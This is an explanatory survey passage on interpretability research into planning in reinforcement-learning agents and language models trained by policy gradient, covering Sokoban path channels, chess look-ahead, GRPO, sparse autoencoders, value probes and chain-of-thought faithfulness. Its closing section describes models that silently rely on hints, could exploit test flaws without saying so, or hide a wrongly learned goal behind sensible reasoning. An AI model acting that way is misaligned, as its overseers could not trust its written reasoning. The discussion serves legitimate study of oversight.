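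The box edits changed the agent's next action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. In many of the failures, the intended push would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. For edits to the agent's own direction, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent, far below those of Bush and colleagues. The levels were harder than in that study, and the edits changed only the current square instead of a whole route. When the edits stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

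The same study examined why the agent often starts a level by walking in a circle, returning to where it began without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. The agent has no "wait" action, so it appears to circle to get more time to compute. The decoded plans were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster during them. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps first removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

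The extra thinking time prevents some irreversible mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it would have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network compares several complete plans. They tried to train a probe to read the value of each plan, but failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

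### How the channels build a route

A probe combines many channels, so it doesn't show which of them the network uses. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network, 32 in each layer, and found that many represent part of a plan on their own. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

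| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No pattern found | 21 |

The researchers call the first three groups path channels. They then studied the kernels that connect them. A kernel is a small grid of weights that calculates a square's new activation from the old activations around it. The network builds a route in five steps:

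1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels lengthen each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In the "box right" channel, for instance, activity at one square spreads to the square on its right, where the box would be after the push. Weaker kernels pass activity to a channel for another direction, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.
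3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.
5. **Act.** The next-action channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square and pass it to the final block.

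Some path channels hold moves for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first is over.

Experiments that changed the network's weights supported this account. On a board with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels left both routes active. The researchers also used their description of the mechanism to work out a change that gave the agent a new ability. They multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, which helped the network maintain longer paths, and it solved a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

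The mechanism also bears on whether a policy network keeps a trace of the values that shaped it in training. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to Q-values because targets make the activations positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network selects the strongest one. However, the activations don't include the penalty for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that path connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this timing to make it choose the longer one. The activations are therefore not estimates of return, which may be why the earlier probe for plan values failed.

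The paper calls the agent a "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. That label depends on treating the path activations as values. The evidence that the network builds and selects routes is much stronger than the evidence that it has a goal in any further sense.

### How much of the behaviour this covers

The paper describes its account as partial. It labels 75 of the 96 channels, and the best overall test of the labels is to remove the information that channels carry from one step to the next. Removing it from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Removing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 path channels chosen at random. Most of the long-term planning therefore depends on the path channels, but the rest of the network also contributes.

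The researchers could also change single actions. Editing the box and agent channels made the agent take the different action they intended in 88.1 per cent of cases, and editing one group of next-action channels did so in 99.7 per cent. The second figure tells us less about planning because those channels come just before the output. None of these figures measures how often the five-step account would by itself predict the agent's move.

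The detailed analysis covers one trained network, although the researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others. They have not established how the critic works, but they suggest that it probably counts the active squares in the path channels.

AI agents can now repeat part of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents had no web access. Du and Chung divided the paper by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. They did best at finding representations with probes and worse at interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search. The paper may have been in the language models' training data, but other research systems using the same models recovered less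 than a fifth of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

### Chess networks that learn from search

Chess programs offer a comparison because their networks have both a policy output and a value output. DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero learn by playing against themselves. For every move, a search guided by the network tries out many continuations. The policy output then learns to match how often the search tried each move, and the value output learns to predict the result of the game, so the training method is neither Q-learning nor policy gradient.

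*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that simple models could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the network had never seen a human game. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have. The researchers turned each concept into a set of puzzles, and their work with four leading grandmasters indicated that people can understand and apply them. A grandmaster who learns a concept this way knows something the network represents, but not how the network computes it or when it affects a move.

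In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's policy network, without its search program, on 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the activations at that second move's destination square with ones from a slightly altered position. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, depending on the position.

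A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each layer of the chess network Leela through the policy output to see which move the network would have chosen from that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and interfering with them made the right move even less likely. The later layers tended to replace sacrifices and checks with quieter moves. When the researchers shifted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

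In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one the policy preferred. Comparing these values is the same check as combining a critic with a simulator, and it would have alerted an observer to a mistake that the move probabilities did not reveal. However, the researchers had kept only puzzles in which the network played the rest of the solution correctly once it was given the first move, which probably makes the value output look more reliable than it would be in ordinary positions.

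Sandmann and colleagues' result also limits what one can conclude from a decoded plan. The Sokoban agent usually carried out the plan that researchers decoded from its memory, but they had to test this because a later part of the network could have overridden the plan.

### Whether anyone has taken a value-based network apart

No one appears to have published an equally detailed account of how a value-based network plans. The maps of DQN's last hidden layer grouped similar game states but did not show how the network calculates a Q-value. *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018) proposed a new Q-learning network that is easier to study, rather than explaining an ordinary one.

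The probes and interventions would also work on a Q-learner, since they use activations and moves, not action probabilities or a critic. The most direct comparison would be to train the DRC's layers to output a Q-value for each action, then look for path channels. If they appeared, an observer would have both the Q-values and the agent's intended route. Belief maps also show where an agent expects to go, but the agent has to learn them during training, whereas researchers can train a probe on a finished agent.

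The Sokoban agent may also be unusually easy to interpret. It has only 1.29 million weights. Its memory has a place for every square of the board, so a route in the game appears as a route in the activations. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

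## Language models trained by policy gradient

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. They then usually improve it by policy gradient, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the model has no memory laid out like a board, so researchers don't know in advance where to look for a plan. But the model can write out its reasoning, which none of the other agents can do.

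### A policy over tokens

Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on training language models, matches the terms of reinforcement learning to text:

| Term | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Change of state | The new token joins the text |
| Episode | One complete answer |
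| Reward | A score for the finished answer |
| Discount factor γ | Usually 1 |

The score can come from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. In maths and programming, a program can check the answer instead.

A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so an observer can see the alternatives but not how good each would have been. Suppose the model is multiplying 17 by 24 and has written "340 +". It gives "68" a probability of 0.90, and "78" and "17" 0.05 each. Writing "78" would be a mistake, while "17" could begin "17 × 4", which is slower but just as good. As at the robot's junction, these two options have equal probabilities but very different values.

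Text is easier to experiment on than a patient or a robot because anyone who can run the model can restart it from exactly the same point. To estimate the value of writing "17", one can add it to the text, let the model finish the answer 100 times, and count the correct results. If 96 are correct, the action value is about 0.96. This requires a way to check answers, and repeating it for every token of a long answer takes a lot of computation.

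### Training without a critic

Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ChatGPT's training used a variant of PPO. The method involves four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the original policy, and a critic. Training penalises the policy for drifting too far from the frozen copy. The critic is also a large language model, and it estimates a separate value for every token.

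Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward r_i compares with the rest:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

Here std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. If all eight earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero.

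GRPO then applies PPO's clipped update, using the same advantage for every token in an answer. Every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58, even if the answer has nine good steps and one mistake, and every token in a correct answer gets 1.73, even those in a mistake that the model later fixed. This can still work over many answers, because good steps occur more often in correct ones. But GRPO never estimates the value of a single step. With PPO, someone who kept the critic could look for the token where its estimate of the expected reward fell.

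Much of GRPO's appeal is practical. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, estimates that removing the critic frees close to half the memory of a training run. *CRAFT* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto choice for training models to reason, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it is rapidly becoming the standard for models that act as agents. Several newer methods modify it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes DAPO, which changes the clipping and the choice of prompts, and GSPO, which compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

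Critics are still used, however. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists PPO alongside GRPO as widely used, and *CATPO* (2026) cites VAPO, a method that returns to learned values.

The penalty for drifting from the original model could in principle restore some of the missing information. It works like the entropy bonus behind VIPER's log-probability formula. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy satisfies

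β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where π_ref is the original model, and Q and V take future penalties into account. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled a token's probability, its advantage is about 0.07. But the formula holds only for a policy that has fully converged, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models turn the penalty off.

### Connections before and after training

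Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four language models of about 7 billion weights before and after further training on maths or code. They studied the connections through which the output of one part of the network reaches later parts. Removing a connection and measuring the damage would take too long for every connection, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

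ΔL ≈ −⟨∇_H L, O⟩

O is the output the connection carries, H is the input to the later part, and L measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

They kept only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly and at similar length. The table shows three of the pairs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the first half of an average-length answer.

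| Model and added training | Average strength (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy of strengths | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

Higher entropy means the connection strengths are more varied, and lower kurtosis means a few extreme connections dominate less. After GRPO or PPO, the average connection was stronger and the activity less concentrated. The analysis of the fourth pair, also trained with GRPO, ran out of memory at this length but showed the same pattern on shorter stretches. Exceptions occurred mostly when the researchers analysed only the first few per cent of an answer.

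The model trained with DPO (direct preference optimization) didn't become more active on average. DPO learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers, while PPO and GRPO learn from answers the model has just written. Zhang and colleagues think training on new answers explains the difference, because it exposes the model to a wider range of reasoning. The comparison is suggestive, but the DPO model comes from a different family from two of the others and had different earlier training from all three. A better control would have been each original model after the same amount of extra training without reinforcement learning.

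These figures describe how activity spreads through the network. They don't show what the stronger connections compute, or why a model gave a particular answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what has changed, researchers need parts of the network that they can name. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. A single number in it often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling the numbers one by one tends to fail.

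Sparse autoencoders, which the study of the Heist agent also used, are meant to separate such mixtures. In a language model, they turn the residual stream x into a longer list of features z and then rebuild x from it:

z = TopK( W_enc x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In this version, TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the constants b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, training tends to produce features that each represent something common enough to be useful.

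Each feature's direction is the column of W_dec that it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text where it is most active. They can then test the label by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream (steering) or by removing the feature's contribution (ablation).

The features may not be the units the network itself uses. Barez and colleagues' review of the field lists known failures that include features that never activate, duplicate features, single concepts split over several features, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. The last problem makes it hard to compare a model before and after training, because feature 500 in one autoencoder does not correspond to feature 500 in another.

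### Tracking features through training

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the numbering problem by training one autoencoder on activations from the original model and all its later versions. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion weights, and saved it every 50 steps during 600 steps of GRPO. The autoencoder turned the 1,536 numbers in one late layer into 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. They then measured how each feature's average activation changed from the first version to the last.

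About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest shift was more than four times as big in layer 27, near the output, as in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the things and units in the problem and to connecting phrases. About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

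Training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared inside a special marker. In one example, the original model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the marker, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included it. The researchers therefore scored each answer in three ways, then tried steering the original model with the strengthened features.

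| Model | Correct and marked | Correct in any format | Marker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training mostly made the model mark its answers. Adding the features had the same effect, but adding random directions did not. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80 per cent of the gain, but in these results the steered model slightly outscored the trained one. When correct answers are counted regardless of format, the improvement is within the margin of error.

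Longer training changed more than the format. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. But the model may have been learning to produce solutions more reliably rather than to find new ones. For a related model, the researchers took 29 problems that the trained version got right but the original got wrong with its most likely answer. The original solved 23.5 per cent of them on a single random try, but solved each one at least once in 64 tries. These were school maths problems, so the result may not extend to harder ones.

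The researchers also found a small set of features that the model depends on for arithmetic. Ablating them reduced the trained model's GSM8K score from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while ablating a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model gained only 6 of the roughly 34 points that training added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original.

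These experiments are good evidence that the formatting features affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that little else changed, because the autoencoder's reconstructions missed about half of the variation in the activations. The researchers also measured the shifts only at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The larger models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, had similar formatting features, but ablating them gave inconclusive results. The paper describes a planned test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but reports no results from it.

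The broad changes that Zhang and colleagues found are compatible with the concentrated changes found in this study. Zhang and colleagues measured connections while the model was writing, and this study measured named features just before it started. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and a short list of formatting features could do that if a reader mistook it for a full account of the training.

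### Expected success in the activations

GRPO doesn't train a value estimate, but the network may contain one anyway. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Llama 3 70B while it learned a simple game from its prompt. In each round, the model chose left or right twice, with a reward after the second choice. Over 30 rounds, it often learned the best route, although its weights never changed.

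A Q-learning formula predicted the model's choices better than a formula that considered only the immediate reward. The researchers then searched the model's layers for features that correlated with the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate in the Q-learning update. The best-matching feature in one middle layer had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Setting that feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid. Removing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions significantly worse, while removing features unrelated to the error had little effect.

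These features concern a game described in the prompt, not the model's own training rewards. In the grid task, they follow the values of another agent. Demircan and colleagues attribute them to learning to predict text. The experiments show that a language model can compute something like a value when the text requires it, but not that it does so when it answers a maths question.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a more general sense of being on the right track. They wrote 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from scores of +1 and −1. They took the average activations of Qwen3-8B just after the text satisfied the rule and subtracted the average from just before. The resulting direction also separated the two stages for rules that were not used to build it, with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that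 a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

The direction also worked on competition maths problems. Activations along it were higher when the model was about to write that its answer was correct, and fell just before the model wrote "Wait" or "Actually" and backtracked. Adding the direction made the model backtrack less and express more confidence, and subtracting it did the opposite. The measure mainly follows the model's confidence, so it could be high for a wrong answer if the model is confident in it.

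The direction also differs from a Q-value in how it affects choices. When Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer one word in a list, the preferred word had the highest activation 36.2 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. But raising the activation of an option in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, whereas a Q-learner would have switched to the option with the higher value. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects confidence in what the model is already doing.

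Other researchers have looked for values in individual numbers of the residual stream. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. The network's predictions before the first token were about as good when it read less than 1 per cent of the numbers. In a 7-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning, setting the most important 1 per cent to zero in one layer cut the maths score from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing random numbers left the score between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent.

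Xu and colleagues call these "value neurons", but the drop doesn't prove that they store a value. The paper acknowledges that the numbers may just be large ones that many computations depend on. Scores on factual questions changed by less than 4 points, which the researchers take as a sign that the damage is specific to reward. But factual answers are short, so small errors have less time to build up than in a long calculation.

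*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic used in training with a linear probe that predicts reward from the policy's activations and its uncertainty about its tokens. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and the prediction from each serves as the baseline for the other. Suppose the first answer is correct (reward 1) and the second is wrong (reward 0), and the probe predicts 0.3 from the first and 0.4 from the second. The first answer's advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the second's is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The method swaps the predictions because an answer that influenced its own baseline would distort the update.

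The probe was about as accurate as a separate critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate. Models trained with the probe outperformed models trained with DAPO on the same computing budget. So an observer can recover a useful estimate of V(s) from a policy that has no critic. But the estimate is for the prompt as a whole and does not show which step of the answer was good.

Reading the value of a single step is harder. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) shows that a probe can read this value only if the activations keep all the information in the text so far that bears on the outcome. Longer reasoning can also make the signal harder to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on a model set to reason at length predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76.

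Language models do contain information about their chances of success, but these studies don't show that policy-gradient training put it there.

### The written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps look like the explanation that other agents lack. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the state, so the steps can affect the answer. Anyone can test whether they do by deleting or changing a step and letting the model continue.

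But the text can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, much as walking in circles helped the Sokoban agent. A reward for the final answer also doesn't require the steps to show accurately how the model reached it.

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues used this test on reasoning models and found that the models rarely mentioned hints that had influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) finds that faithfulness depends on where a cue appears and how the model receives it.

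A 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, which *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also describes, compared a model's chain of thought with its activations. To predict whether the model would use a hint, probes read its activations before it had written any reasoning. These probes were as accurate as a second language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes that read the activations after the reasoning were more accurate. The activations therefore contained information about the hint's influence that the second model missed in the text.

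The written steps can still be true when they leave out a hint. Suppose someone asks for 17 × 24 and suggests 408. The model might multiply the numbers to check this answer but never mention that the user suggested it. The calculation would be correct and could be why the model accepted the answer, but a reader would not learn that the hint had played a part. Some researchers therefore argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

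Experiments also provide direct evidence that reasoning steps contribute to answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from a model that was reasoning step by step into the same model answering directly. Copying a single state recovered the answer 17 per cent of the time in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some points in the reasoning therefore carry what the model needs for the answer, although most do not do so alone. Similarly, when Du and colleagues ablated the arithmetic features, the model still wrote orderly steps, but the numbers in them were wrong and it got more answers wrong.

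The text's usefulness depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone checking a proof or a calculation can verify each step, whether or not it describes what happened inside the network. Someone looking for bad behaviour can learn a lot if the model writes that it is relying on a hint or exploiting a flaw in a test, but the model may do these things without mentioning them. Predicting what the model will do on a different question is harder, because the text may leave out influences on its behaviour. For example, an agent that has learned the wrong goal, like the one in CoinRun, could give a sensible reason for every move in ordinary levels without revealing that goal.

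Tidy reasoning is not evidence of faithfulness either. The features that training strengthened in the small Qwen model mark step breaks and formatting, so reinforcement learning can make an answer look more methodical without changing the calculation much. It can also remove the reasoning. In one heavily trained run, the model learned to write only the marked answer to the training questions, so its average answer to them shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. It still wrote answers of normal length to new questions.
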